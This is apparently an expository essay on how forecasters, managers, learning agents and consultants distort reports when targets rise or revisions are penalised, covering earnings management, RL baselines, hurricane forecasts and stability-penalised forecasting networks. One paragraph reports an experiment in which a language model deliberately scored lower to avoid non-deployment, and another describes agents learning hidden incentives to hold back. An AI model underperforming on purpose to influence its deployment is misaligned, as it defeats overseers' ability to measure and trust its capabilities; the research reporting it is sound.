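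The strongest effect was at zero profit, a fixed threshold that does not depend on the firm's past results. The study is therefore better evidence that managers respond to thresholds in general than that past results have a special effect. Degeorge and colleagues also did not try to separate changes in bookkeeping from real actions, such as delaying maintenance or cutting prices to bring sales forward.

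Healy (1985) found that managers were more likely to make accounting choices that lowered reported income when extra profit would bring no extra bonus, either because their bonus was at its maximum or because it was out of reach. Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan (1995) found the same for managers at the maximum, but not for those who had no chance of a bonus.

Roychowdhury notes in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation* that, apart from the jump in the number of firms at zero profit, researchers had found little evidence of manipulation to avoid losses. The jump could therefore have other explanations, though the poorer later results in Degeorge and colleagues' data fit manipulation well.

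Myers, Myers and Skinner (2007) found more firms with long runs of rising earnings than they expected, and treated the excess as initial evidence of earnings management. That inference depends on how the expected number is calculated, because if some firms grow steadily for years, long runs will be more common than a model of independent ups and downs would predict. But the motive is widespread, as 96.9% of the chief financial officers surveyed by Graham and colleagues (2005) preferred a smooth earnings path.

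*Maintaining a Reputation for Consistently Beating Earnings Expectations and the Slippery Slope* examines firms that the US Securities and Exchange Commission later accused of manipulating earnings. In the twelve quarters before the manipulation began, these firms beat analysts' forecasts about 86% of the time, compared with 75% for similar firms. They continued to beat forecasts during the manipulation, but by smaller margins, and the manipulation often ended with a miss. Their path looks much like that of the firm that ran out of reserves in its fifth year. However, the sample includes only firms that attracted enforcement, and a long record of success could also reflect aggressive managers who would have manipulated earnings anyway.

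Hedge fund managers have a similar motive to smooth their monthly returns. Suppose a fund's true returns are independent from month to month, and the manager reports the average of this month's return and last month's. The long-run average stays the same, but the volatility of the reported returns falls by 29%, so the ratio of average return to volatility, a common measure of performance, rises by 41%. Consecutive reported returns also have a correlation of 0.5.

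A manager can report the same smooth returns without meaning to mislead. If a fund owns bonds or property that rarely trade, the manager may have to value them from old prices, so part of each month's gain or loss appears a month late. Smoothness alone can't distinguish the two cases. Old prices should delay gains and losses equally, whereas a manager protecting a record has more reason to delay losses and to save gains for bad months. That asymmetry would be better evidence of distortion, especially if it disappeared when auditors checked the valuations.

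### A rising average that does no harm

Many reinforcement learning methods also compare results with a standard that rises as the agent improves, yet they create no ratchet effect. *Policy-gradient* methods make an action more or less likely in proportion to its credit. To reduce noise, they often calculate this credit by subtracting a *baseline*, such as a running average of past rewards, from the reward. If the average is 5, a reward of 6 earns a credit of +1, but once the average reaches 6, the same reward earns 0.

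To see why the agent has no reason to keep the average low, suppose it chooses action A with probability p and action B otherwise. The actions earn R_A and R_B, and the baseline is c. Training adjusts a single number that controls p. In the standard method, choosing A changes this number in proportion to (1 − p)(R_A − c), and choosing B changes it in proportion to −p(R_B − c). Weighted by how often the agent chooses each action, the average change is

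p(1 − p)(R_A − c) − (1 − p)p(R_B − c) = p(1 − p)(R_A − R_B).

The baseline cancels, so training favours the better action whether c is 0 or 500. A good result today raises the average that training will subtract tomorrow. But training scores today's action as today's reward minus the old average, so the increase never lowers that action's score. In terms of the worker's two-year formula, μ is above zero but δ is zero.

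The baseline cancels only if it does not depend on the action that training is crediting. Some methods for language models break this condition slightly, because their baseline is the average reward of several answers to one question, including the answer being credited. With eight answers, each one adds an eighth of its reward to its own baseline, which makes the average change an eighth smaller but leaves its direction the same.

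A ratchet appears if the programmer makes the comparison with past scores part of the task. Suppose an agent plays ten rounds in one episode, and its reward for each round is its score minus its score in the previous round. An extra point in one round adds 1 to that round's reward and subtracts 1 from the next. With a discount factor of γ, the point is worth 1 − γ to the agent in every round except the last. At γ = 0.9, the agent keeps a tenth of the incentive, as the worker did.

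### Learning agents and targets that adapt to them

*Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) trained an agent against a target that rose with its own past results. The agent had to pack boxes into the smallest possible container. After each game, the program compared the agent's score with its last 250 scores. In one version, the agent received +1 if it beat the 75th percentile and −1 if it fell below it, with ties settled at random. A perfect score always earned +1.

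The agent did not seem to hold back. It learned faster and packed better than a version that received its raw score, including when the threshold was set at the 50th or 90th percentile. Each game was a separate episode, so training credited moves only with the result of their own game. A good score made later games harder to win but did not reduce the credit for the moves that had produced it. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of related methods, describes it as unclear whether simpler comparisons with an agent's own best result bring the same benefit.

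A short credit horizon does not always give this protection. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, had agents choose at each step to "cooperate" or "defect". Cooperating reduced the immediate reward by half a point but raised the next step's reward by a full point. The experiment had no explicit target, but holding back to keep a target low similarly gives up immediate reward for later reward. With γ = 0, an agent should ignore the later benefit and defect, and agents trained with a simple policy-gradient method did so.

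Krueger and colleagues then trained many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. Many of these agents learned to cooperate, even though each agent's own training still used γ = 0. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects loses half a point, so selecting by results can favour cooperators. A developer who trains several versions of a system and keeps the one with the best record could reintroduce a long horizon in the same way.

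Another algorithm, Q-learning, sometimes learned to cooperate without any selection between agents. In three of five runs with γ = 0, the agents kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. An agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so its current reward includes the benefit of its previous action, and the algorithm wrongly credits that benefit to the current action. Krueger and colleagues reduced unwanted cooperation in the populations of agents by moving them between copies of the environment, so that one agent's sacrifice benefited another. This worked well in most of these tests, but small populations with frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

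A language model may also act on a later consequence because its instructions mention it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI systems, describes an experiment in which a model had the goal of advancing mathematical research. The model read that it would not be deployed if it answered more than 50% of the questions correctly. It then scored lower than it did without the warning, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform. Because the threshold was fixed and the instructions stated the penalty, this is only indirect evidence about how a model would respond to rising targets.

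Auctions provide a clearer case of a program trained to influence its own future standard. *Learning to bid in revenue-maximizing auctions* (Nedelec, El Karoui and Perchet, 2019) studies auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid or a personal minimum price, whichever is higher. The seller sets each bidder's minimum from the pattern of that bidder's bids. A bidder who considers only the present auction should bid what the item is worth to it. Nedelec and colleagues trained a small neural network to maximise its long-run profit, taking into account how its bids affect its minimum price.

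Against one honest rival, the trained bidder earned an average of 0.45 per auction, compared with 0.30 for honest bidding. It earned 0.64 in the Myerson auction, which maximises the seller's revenue when bidders are honest and also uses past bids to decide who wins. The seller's rule was built into the network's training objective, so the network did not have to discover it. In *Adversarial learning for revenue-maximizing auctions* (2019), bidders instead have to learn by trial and error how the seller responds.

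Sometimes the best distortion includes bidding high. Suppose the item's value to the bidder varies between auctions, with an average of 1, and follows the exponential distribution that Nedelec and colleagues used. Honest bids lead the seller to set a minimum price of 1. The bidder can bid more than the item is worth whenever its value is below 1, for example 0.61 for an item worth 0.5. If the bidder raises all of its low bids in the right proportions, every minimum from 0.37 to 1 brings the seller the same revenue from this bidder. A seller who then chooses the lowest of these prices will accept all of the bidder's bids. The bidder loses money on some purchases but wins more auctions, and its total profit rises. The trained bidder's advantage over honest bidding shrank from 50% with one rival to 14% with three.

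## Penalties for revising a forecast

A forecaster also helps to set its own future standard when an evaluator dislikes revisions, because each report becomes the point from which the evaluator measures the next change. The steady forecaster in the bill example came first under a rule that looked only at the size of changes. Most evaluators want accuracy as well, so suppose the forecaster tries to keep this total low:

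(r₁ − y)² + (r₂ − y)² + λ(r₂ − r₁)².

The reports on Monday and Friday are r₁ and r₂, the outcome is y, and λ is the weight on stability. Call the forecaster's beliefs on the two days p₁ and p₂. By Friday, r₁ is fixed, and the part of the expected total that r₂ can still change is (r₂ − p₂)² + λ(r₂ − r₁)². This is lowest at

r₂ = (p₂ + λr₁)/(1 + λ),

where it equals (p₂ − r₁)² × λ/(1 + λ).

On Monday the forecaster doesn't know p₂, but if it updates its beliefs correctly, the expected value of p₂ is p₁ (the martingale property). The average of (p₂ − r₁)² is therefore (p₁ − r₁)² plus the variance of p₂, which doesn't depend on the report. Reporting r₁ = p₁ thus maximizes Monday's expected accuracy and minimizes Friday's expected loss, so the forecaster reports honestly on Monday and reports (p₂ + λp₁)/(1 + λ) on Friday.

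With λ = 1, a forecaster whose belief moves from 0.5 to 0.9 reports 0.7. Reporting a value between one's current belief and one's earlier report is called *shading*. An honest report of 0.9 would incur a penalty of 0.16. Reporting 0.7 incurs a penalty of 0.04 and loses 0.04 in accuracy, half as much in total.

A reader who knows λ can recover the forecaster's belief by calculating r₂ + λ(r₂ − r₁), which here gives 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. The evaluator in Lovén and Tarkoma's model could correct for inflated claims in the same way, but the public rarely knows how much weight a forecaster puts on stability.

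Suppose a third report follows under the same rule, and the forecaster's belief rises to 0.9 on Friday and stays there. Its best reports are then 0.5, 0.74 and 0.82. Friday's report moves further than it would if it were the last, because any part of the change left out on Friday makes the next revision larger. An honest forecaster would revise once, but this one revises twice in the same direction, which is the kind of predictability that statistical tests for shading check for.

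### A charge for every point of change

The result changes if the penalty is λ|r₂ − r₁|, which grows by the same amount for every point of movement. Moving Friday's report slightly closer to the belief improves accuracy at a rate of twice the remaining gap and increases the penalty at a rate of λ, so it is worthwhile only while the gap is larger than λ/2. The report therefore stays put unless the belief has moved by more than λ/2, in which case the report moves to λ/2 short of the belief.

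Starting from a report of 0.5, the two penalties lead to these reports on Friday:

| Belief on Friday | Squared penalty, λ = 1 | Absolute penalty, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.525 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.8 |

A forecaster facing the squared penalty passes on part of every piece of news, but one facing the absolute penalty leaves out small pieces entirely. The reader can't recover them, because a report of 0.5 is compatible with any belief from 0.3 to 0.7. If λ were 1, this forecaster would report 0.5 whatever the committee did, just as the steady forecaster does.

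The absolute penalty can also distort the first report. It doesn't in the original example, where the belief is equally likely to rise or fall by 0.4. But suppose the committee has a one in five chance of approving the bill. Approval would raise the forecaster's belief to 0.8; otherwise the belief would fall to 0.1. Monday's belief is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24, but with λ = 0.4 the best report is 0.20.

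Excluding the part that no report can change, the average total is 0.0525 for an honest report of 0.24 and 0.0496 for a report of 0.20. The absolute penalty is the same per point for large and small revisions, so the forecaster does better by starting closer to the likely later belief and occasionally making a large correction. The squared penalty is higher per point for large revisions, which exactly offsets their rarity. In this example, the forecaster understates the probability of the unlikely outcome on Monday and then, if the committee approves the bill, reports 0.6 instead of 0.8.

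### Why hurricane forecasters move in small steps

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center work under an informal penalty for revising their forecasts. Every six hours, the Center publishes a new forecast of each storm's track for up to five days ahead. In slides for a training workshop, *Tropical Cyclone Track Prediction*, Zelinsky and Pasch (2023) repeat the Center's long-standing advice to stay close to the previous official forecast. In an earlier set, *Introduction to the NHC Forecast Process*, Berg and Brown (2011) give this advice under the heading "Don't Make Any Sudden Moves!", but allow such moves when forecasters really have to make them. They give similar advice for forecasts of a storm's strength, and note that the Center rarely forecasts rapid changes in strength.

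Storm forecasters most fear having to reverse a revision. They call it "windshield wipering" when the predicted track swings from side to side, and "tromboning" when the predicted position slides back and forth along the track. After a reversal, people who prepared in response to the first change may be slower to respond next time.

Honest forecasters cannot avoid reversals. An honest forecaster's next revision is unpredictable, so if upward and downward revisions are equally likely, about half of all revisions will reverse the one before. Better information can make the revisions smaller, but a forecaster who wants to reverse direction less often has to withhold some of what they know.

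Both sets of slides use Hurricane Dennis to show the benefit of caution. At midday on 6 July, the official track reached the coast at the western end of the Florida Panhandle, near the average of the computer models. Six hours later the models shifted sharply west, towards New Orleans, but the forecasters moved their track only as far as Alabama. Twelve hours after that, most of the models swung back east, which left the official track near the middle of their predictions and very close to the path Dennis took. But an instructor would choose a case where caution worked. If the models had been right about New Orleans, the same small revision would have given the city half a day less warning.

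In Berg and Brown's account of Hurricane Irene in 2011, forecasters lagged behind the models. Late on 21 August, the average of the models moved slightly west, while the official track moved east towards it but remained to its west. The forecasters were apparently still catching up with an earlier shift. They moved the track east again in each of the next two forecasts, which still left it slightly west of the average. Three days later, though, the models jumped further offshore and returned within twelve hours, much as they had with Dennis.

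Forecasters also have a physical reason to wait, because the centre of a hurricane wobbles around its general path and they can rarely predict the wobbles. Zelinsky and Pasch therefore tell trainees that it is "better to lag events a little bit" than to go back and forth, and that the Center usually waits several hours before announcing a change in a storm's direction. This practice resembles the absolute penalty, under which small movements don't change the report. But a forecaster who cared only about accuracy would also ignore a wobble that would soon disappear.

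### Filtering or shading?

That is the best objection to treating continuity as a distortion. Suppose yesterday's computer run put landfall at mile 0 on some coast and today's puts it at mile 100. If the two runs have independent errors of the same typical size, the most accurate estimate is mile 50. More generally, if m₁ and m₂ are the old and new runs, the best estimate is

(m₂ + k·m₁)/(1 + k),

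where k is the variance of today's error divided by the variance of yesterday's. This is the shading formula with k in place of λ. A forecaster who moves halfway towards the new run may therefore be filtering out noise as well as possible. Successive runs of a real model share many of their errors, and today's run is usually the better one, so the old run generally deserves less weight than in this example.

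The Center's record is fairly consistent with good filtering. In 2024, its Atlantic track forecasts were the most accurate in its history at every range from 12 hours to five days, and they beat every model at four and five days (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025, *Forecast Verification Report*). Squires (2025), citing the Center's preliminary figures, reports that the official forecasts outperformed all the individual models that year and changed less from one forecast to the next than the global models did. Heavy shading should have made the forecasts less accurate.

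But a single model is an easy standard to beat. An average of several models is a more informative comparison, because some of their errors cancel and the average is usually more accurate and steadier than the individual models. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the official forecasts with a standard average of models for 2023 to 2025. At four and five days, the official Atlantic forecasts were about as accurate as the average and changed less. In the eastern Pacific, the average was equally accurate or slightly better, and the official forecasts were again steadier.

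The forecasters' predictions therefore have somewhat more continuity than an average of the latest runs would, with little or no loss of accuracy. The forecasters might be making good use of older runs, which that average leaves out. They might also be holding back a small part of justified revisions. If accuracy is measured by squared error, holding back a tenth of a justified revision loses only a hundredth of the improvement it would have brought, which would be very hard to detect in a few seasons of storms.

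The Center could separate the two explanations by asking forecasters to record their best estimate of the track before they settle on the official one. If the official track regularly fell between that estimate and the previous official track, the forecasters would be shading their forecasts. A second forecaster could also work from the same models, old and new, without seeing the previous official track. If the second forecaster's tracks were more accurate, the official forecasters would be giving the old forecast too much weight, though perhaps out of habit rather than concern about credibility.

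Past forecasts can also show whether forecasters revise too little. If they do, storms will tend to end up further in the direction of the latest revision than forecast. Overconfidence in old information, as in Adam and colleagues' model, would produce the same pattern, so a stronger test would also compare forecasts made under different incentives. Few people notice a reversal when a storm is far out at sea. If forecasters responded less to the same shift in the models when a storm threatened a city, concern for credibility would be a likely reason. The comparison would have to allow for differences in data, because aircraft collect more observations near land. Cangialosi and colleagues think this is why track forecasts are more accurate when US coastal warnings are in effect.

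Automation may make it easier to measure how much accuracy forecasters lose by preferring continuity. Zelinsky and colleagues are developing a program that produces a "first guess" for the forecaster by combining the models' output with numerical measures of consistency. It also shows how much the guess would change the last forecast. They aim to give forecasters more time to interpret the models and communicate the danger. Once a program applies the preference for continuity, its developers can run it with and without that preference on the same storms and compare the accuracy of the forecasts.

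The economist William Nordhaus reported in 1987 that an economic forecaster had admitted to smoothing his forecasts because accurate but jumpy ones would "drive his customers crazy". *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (Van Belle, Wen and colleagues, 2026) quotes the remark as one reason to build stability into forecasting models directly.

### The Flip-Flop Index

An evaluator who minds reversals need not penalise all change. A forecast that falls steadily from 28 to 21 degrees over a week may simply be following the evidence. The *Flip-Flop Index* measures only the back-and-forth movement in a series of n forecasts of the same event:

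[ |f₁ − f₂| + |f₂ − f₃| + … + |fₙ₋₁ − fₙ| − (highest − lowest) ] / (n − 2).

The sum is the total distance the forecast moved. Subtracting the range removes the minimum movement needed to get between its highest and lowest values. In a steady trend the sum equals the range, so the index is zero however large the trend.

A software tutorial, scores' *Flip-Flop Index*, compares two series that both start at 28 degrees and end at 21:

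| Forecasts, in order of issue | Distance travelled | Range | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28, 25, 26, 20, 18, 23, 21 | 19 | 10 | 9/5 = 1.8 |
| 28, 26, 25, 24, 23, 23, 21 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

*Circular Flip-Flop Index* (Griffiths, Loveday and colleagues, 2021) explains the measure through the decisions of people who use the forecast. Someone might plan a picnic if the chance of rain is below 40% and a museum visit otherwise. Suppose the forecast chance goes from 30% to 50% and then to 35%. It moves 35 points in total over a range of 20, and the index is the difference, 15. Anyone whose threshold lies between 35% and 50%, a span of 15 points, changes plans twice.

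The index does not depend on the outcome, so a forecaster who repeats the same wrong number all week gets a perfect score of zero. In a simulation in the same tutorial, two sets of forecasts had identical squared errors, but the errors in one set kept changing sign. The index was above 1 for about 19% of the series in the steadier set and 85% in the other. Griffiths and colleagues treat the index as a complement to measures of skill, and warn that too much stability, like too little, may be a sign of problems.

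If an evaluator did reward a low index, forecasters would have a reason to understate reversals in their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster's belief starts at 0.5 on the first day and moves up or down by 0.2, with equal probability, on each of the next two days. The penalty is the sum of the squared errors of all three reports plus 0.2 times the index. If the belief goes from 0.5 to 0.7 and back to 0.5, the best reports are 0.5, 0.65 and 0.6. The forecaster reports only part of the fall on the last day, and it reports less than the full rise on the second day because there is an even chance that the belief will fall back. If the belief instead rises to 0.9 on the last day, the forecaster reports 0.9, but its second-day report is still 0.65 rather than 0.7.

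Griffiths and colleagues also used a version of the index for wind directions to compare Australia's official forecasts, which meteorologists often based on weather models and adjusted by hand, with an automatic blend of such models. In southern Australia in the winter of 2020, the two were about equally skilful and stable at longer ranges. Over the last three days before the event, the automatic blend was slightly more skilful, and its index exceeded 30 degrees only 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the official forecasts. The blend was steadier even though it had no reputation to protect, which supports the view that averaging can produce a good deal of continuity by itself.

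This version of the index does not cover hurricane tracks, which involve a position on a map. In *Spare change* (2015), Fowler, Brown and colleagues noted that there was no simple way to measure the windshield-wiper effect in these tracks.

### Training networks to change their forecasts less

Some developers now put the penalty directly into the training of forecasting models. Van Belle, Crevits and Verbeke (2023), in *Improving forecast stability using deep learning*, did this with N-BEATS, a neural network that predicts how a series of numbers will continue. The network forecasts the next six months from the data up to this month, then makes another six-month forecast from the data up to last month. The two forecasts overlap in five months, and training minimises

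(1 − λ) × forecast error + λ × difference between the two forecasts,

with λ between 0 and 1. The error term covers both forecasts. It and the difference are root mean squares, scaled by how much the series usually changes from month to month.

The network can learn to react less to the newest data, but it can't move its new forecast towards its earlier one as a person would, because it never receives the earlier forecast as an input. If some of its reaction was to noise, the penalty could make the forecasts more accurate. Van Belle, Crevits and Verbeke found that the penalty made forecasts more stable without making them less accurate, and that it could improve both stability and accuracy.

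Caljon, Vercauteren and colleagues (2024), in *Using dynamic loss weighting to boost improvements in forecast stability*, tested the same network on 1,428 monthly series from a forecasting competition called M3 and 48,000 from its successor, M4. They also tried changing λ during training. A constant forecast is perfectly stable, so a network that starts with a high fixed λ can get stuck making stable but useless predictions. In one of their methods, training draws a new λ at random between 0 and 0.2 at every step. Lower figures are better in both kinds of column:

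| Training | M3 error | M3 revisions | M4 error | M4 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.088 | 0.393 | 1.266 | 0.556 |
| Low fixed λ | 1.089 | 0.382 | 1.256 | 0.537 |
| High fixed λ | 1.088 | 0.352 | 1.274 | 0.364 |
| Random λ up to 0.2 | 1.082 | 0.349 | 1.257 | 0.460 |
| λ set by learned uncertainty | 1.172 | 0.145 | 1.526 | 0.146 |

The random penalty reduced both error and revisions on both datasets, so at least some of what it removed was noise. On M4, the high fixed penalty cut revisions by about 35% and raised error by 0.6%. The method in the last row cut revisions by 74% but raised error by 21%, which means it also removed much useful information.

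A method's stability was a poor predictor of its accuracy. On M3, two older statistical methods had the lowest errors (1.044 and 1.048) but also the largest revisions.

Van Belle, Wen and colleagues extended the approach to forecasts that give a whole range of outcomes with their probabilities. Their accuracy term is a proper scoring rule. They tested the method on the M4 series and on daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products, from a competition called M5. They also tried blending each new forecast with the previous published one after training, using a method from Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues (2025), in *On forecast stability*. An equal blend is exactly the shading rule with λ = 1, so these results put a price on it:

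| Method | M4 loss of accuracy (%) | M4 fall in revisions (%) | M5 loss of accuracy (%) | M5 fall in revisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend, one quarter old | 0.8 | 22.1 | 0.1 | 26.4 |
| Blend, half old | 3.9 | 43.0 | 0.6 | 49.6 |
| Blend, three quarters old | 11.5 | 66.9 | 1.5 | 71.9 |
| First forecast never revised | 29.2 | 100 | 4.3 | 100 |
| Mild penalty in training | 1.0 | 29.9 | 1.0 | 65.0 |
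| Stronger penalty | 5.0 | 56.6 | 5.0 | 86.0 |
| Strongest penalty shown | 10.0 | 68.9 | 10.0 | 91.5 |

The first gains in stability reduce accuracy only slightly, but later ones reduce it much more, as expected when the loss from shading a forecast grows with the square of the shading. The loss also depends on how much new data improve the forecasts. Never revising a forecast worsens accuracy by 29.2% on M4 but by only 4.3% on M5, where more recent sales figures help very little. On M5, never revising even works better than training with the stronger penalties, because a heavy penalty flattens the forecasts themselves, while the unrevised forecast was as good as the network could make it at the time.

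Godahewa and colleagues found a similar split across four datasets. On some, blending made forecasts more accurate and more stable, so the original models must have been overreacting. On others, the blended forecasts were slightly less accurate but much more stable.

Penalising changes in a whole distribution creates a problem that does not arise with a single probability. An honest forecast of next year's sales should normally become narrower as the year approaches, so the forecaster can expect its width to change. The martingale argument that showed the first report stayed honest in the bill example therefore fails for the width. The penalty favours early forecasts that are too narrow and late ones that are too wide. Van Belle, Wen and colleagues note that such penalties may counteract the natural growth of uncertainty at longer ranges. In their tests, the ordinary penalty reduced accuracy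 most in the tails of the distribution. On M4, a 1% overall loss of accuracy meant a loss of 2.4% in the tails and 0.7% in the centre. This matters to a shop that stocks up for unusually high demand, because it depends on the tails. A differently weighted penalty can spread the loss more evenly.

### When revisions cost the user money

Van Belle, Wen and colleagues illustrate the value of stable forecasts with a simulated shopkeeper who orders perishable stock three periods ahead and can change the order twice, at a rising price. Two forecasters are equally accurate at every stage, but one approaches the true value from one side while the other alternates between too high and too low. The shopkeeper earns 0.8% to 3.5% more with the steadier forecaster, but this advantage disappears if the shopkeeper waits for the last forecast before ordering anything.

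The simulation shows that large revisions can be heavily penalized even when accuracy is the same. It does not show that an honest forecaster should shade its forecasts, because neither simulated forecaster reports its best estimate. Each one's bias halves at every step and either keeps or reverses its sign, so anyone who knew the pattern could correct the forecasts.

The shopkeeper can also limit the cost without the forecaster's help. In one of the simulated strategies, the shopkeeper orders more only when the forecast has risen enough to justify the extra charge, and cancels only when it has fallen enough to justify the cancellation fee. Between those points the order stays the same, just as a report does under the absolute penalty. Because the penalty affects only the order, the forecaster can still report honestly. Each user can also apply their own costs, whereas a shaded forecast uses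 the same λ for a family with a few windows to board up and a city deciding whether to evacuate.

The argument assumes that people will use an honest but volatile forecast sensibly. Caljon and colleagues point out that users who lose trust in a forecasting system may start to adjust its output by hand, which can make it less accurate. If they do, a stable forecast that is 1% less accurate could lead to better decisions than one that users keep adjusting.

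## Consistency as evidence of ability

Users who trust a forecaster less after a revision may be reasoning correctly. Suppose an able forecaster reads the evidence correctly 90% of the time and a weak one 60% of the time, and each reports its latest reading on Monday and again on Friday. The two reports agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 82% of the time for the able forecaster and 52% of the time for the weak one. An evaluator who starts out thinking the two kinds equally likely should put the chance that the forecaster is able at 61% after two matching reports and 27% after a change, even before knowing whether either report was right.

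Revising a forecast hurts the forecaster's reputation here, even though nobody has set a penalty for it. This harm depends on how evaluators expect able forecasters to behave. If they expect large changes, forecasters who want a good reputation will make large changes.

### Bold at first, stubborn later

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, studied a manager who adjusts an investment over time while others judge how well the manager learns. In their model, the manager first exaggerates new information and later becomes unwilling to act on it.

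An example shows where both distortions come from. Suppose the value of a project varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a manager gets one noisy reading of it each year. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for an able manager and 2 for a weak one. If both managers are honest, the yearly changes in their best estimates have these standard deviations:

| Change in the estimate | Able manager | Weak manager |
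|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Second year | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Third year | 0.18 | 0.31 |

An able manager learns most of the answer from the first reading, so the first move is large and the later ones are small. A manager who wants to look able should therefore overstate the first reading and understate the later ones. Li (2007), in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, explains that exaggerating the first reading helps only because the manager has no reputation at stake in the starting estimate. A large later move, unlike a large first move away from the common view, contradicts the manager's own earlier decision.

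The squared penalty for revisions left the first report honest and distorted only the later one. Reputation can distort both, in opposite directions, so a study that averaged over a manager's whole career might find no bias. Prendergast and Stole's result also holds whether rewards rise faster or slower as reputation improves, a distinction that matters a great deal in some of the models below.

### When changing one's mind is a good sign

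In Li's own model, revising a report can improve a consultant's reputation. A company's owner hires the consultant to say whether a project is good or bad, with both equally likely. The consultant reports after a first reading of the project and again after a more accurate one. The owner later learns whether the project was good and judges whether the consultant is "smart" or "mediocre", which only the consultant knows. Contracts cannot tie pay to accuracy, so the consultant cares only about future pay, which equals the expected value of their advice on the next project.

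Suppose 30% of consultants are smart. Their first reading is right 80% of the time and their second 90%. A mediocre consultant's first reading is no better than a coin toss, and the second is right 55% of the time. If everyone reports honestly, the owner should conclude the following:

| First report, second report | Chance if smart (%) | Chance if mediocre (%) | Owner's belief that the consultant is smart (%) |
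|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 72 | 27.5 | 53 |
| Wrong, right | 18 | 27.5 | 22 |
| Right, wrong | 8 | 22.5 | 13 |
| Wrong, wrong | 2 | 22.5 | 4 |

Even a consultant who changes to the right answer ends up below the 30% they started with, because the change reveals a mistake.

When a mediocre consultant's two readings disagree, reporting the second gives a 55% chance of a reputation of 22% and a 45% chance of 13%, or 18% on average. Repeating the first report gives a 45% chance of 53% and a 55% chance of 4%, or 26% on average. If pay rises in proportion to reputation, the consultant earns more on average by repeating the first report, even though it came from a coin toss.

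When the two readings disagree, a smart consultant's second reading is right 69% of the time, and the smart consultant has more confidence in it than a mediocre consultant would. Li calls this the case in which the smart agent "improves faster." Following the second reading gives the smart consultant an average reputation of 19.2%, slightly above the 18.8% from repeating the first report.

The owner will realise that mediocre consultants repeat themselves, and will give less credit for matching reports. This makes repetition less attractive, until mediocre consultants gain equally from repeating and from changing. How often they repeat depends on how steeply pay rises with reputation. The table applies Li's equations to two kinds of project and gives the owner's beliefs before the truth comes out:

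| Loss from a bad project, relative to the gain from a good one | Mediocre consultants who repeat after conflicting readings (%) | Belief that the consultant is smart after matching reports (%) | Same belief after a change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 27 | 33 | 23 |
| 3 times | 61 | 28 | 36 |

When mistakes cost little, the owner will act on any consultant's advice, a consultant's pay rises linearly with reputation, and consistency is a sign of ability. When a bad project costs three times what a good one earns, the owner won't invest on a consultant's advice unless the chance that the consultant is smart exceeds about 38%, so below that point the advice is worth nothing. Mediocre consultants then repeat their earlier advice so often that a change of mind becomes the better sign of ability.

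Mediocre consultants keep repeating themselves because the owner regards repetition as a bad sign only until the truth comes out. After that, a consultant who was right twice has a slightly better reputation than one who changed to the right answer, 43% against 42%, and pay depends only on how far reputation exceeds 38%. The mediocre consultant therefore accepts a smaller chance of the higher pay. The smart consultant is surer of the second reading, so that gamble is less attractive.

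The distortion can be large even when smart consultants are very rare. In one of Li's examples, one consultant in a thousand is smart and a mediocre consultant's second reading is right 90% of the time. If a smart consultant's first reading is right 95% of the time and the second is always right, mediocre consultants whose readings conflict still repeat their useless first report half the time.

If mediocre consultants improve faster than smart ones, smart consultants can be the reason the second report is uninformative. Suppose a smart consultant's two readings are both about 99% accurate. When they conflict, neither deserves much more trust than the other, so the smart consultant is tempted to stand by the first report. Mediocre consultants have to do the same to avoid revealing themselves, and the owner learns nothing from the second report. Li also finds that when consultants don't know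 their own ability, consistency is always the better sign of ability, because smart and mediocre consultants face nearly the same temptation when their readings conflict.

### One report or two

The owner could avoid this by asking for a single report after the second reading. The consultant would have no earlier report to defend and would report the second reading honestly. But the owner would lose the first reading, which is useful if the consultant is smart. Suppose the owner knows that the consultant is smart and honest. After a single final report of "good", the project has a 90% chance of being good. After two reports of "good", the chance is 97%, and after "bad" followed by "good", it is only 69%. An owner who needs to be 95% sure before investing would never invest on a single report.

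Asking for both readings at the end does not solve the problem. A consultant who has seen "bad" and then "good" can claim to have seen "good" both times, which looks consistent and is also likely to be right. In Li's model, when the smart agent improves faster, both types do this and the first reading goes unreported. A smart consultant gains more from it than a mediocre one, because the smart consultant's second reading is more likely to be right. Reports collected over time work differently because the consultant has to give the first one before knowing the second reading. Li therefore stresses the timing of the reports rather than their number.

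The owner should ask for two reports over time whenever smart and mediocre consultants would both report honestly, and for one final report whenever both would repeat their first. If only mediocre consultants distort their second report, a single report is better when smart consultants are extremely rare. Two reports are better when smart consultants are more common or the decision requires near certainty, even though some second reports will be false.

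A rule that asks for only one report may also be hard to enforce. If a smart consultant can volunteer an early opinion to show off a good first reading, a mediocre consultant may have to do the same.

### Scoring one well-timed prediction

The owner in Li's model needs to use the forecasts as well as judge the forecaster. The evaluator in Deb, Pai and Said's *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (2018) only wants to identify good forecasters, like a politician who watches a pundit through one election before deciding whether to hire them for the next. The forecaster is equally likely to be good or bad, receives a new signal each period, and wants the job either way. The evaluator announces in advance which combinations of reports and results will lead to an offer.

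Suppose there are three periods, and each reading is right 90% of the time for a good forecaster and 60% for a bad one. An evaluator who could see the readings directly would do best to hire only when all three were right. A bad forecaster gets exactly two right 43% of the time and a good one only 24%, so two out of three is evidence against the forecaster. When the election result is a poor guide to what voters wanted, it can even make sense to hire someone whose readings all agreed and were all wrong, because such agreement suggests precise information and the result may have been a fluke.

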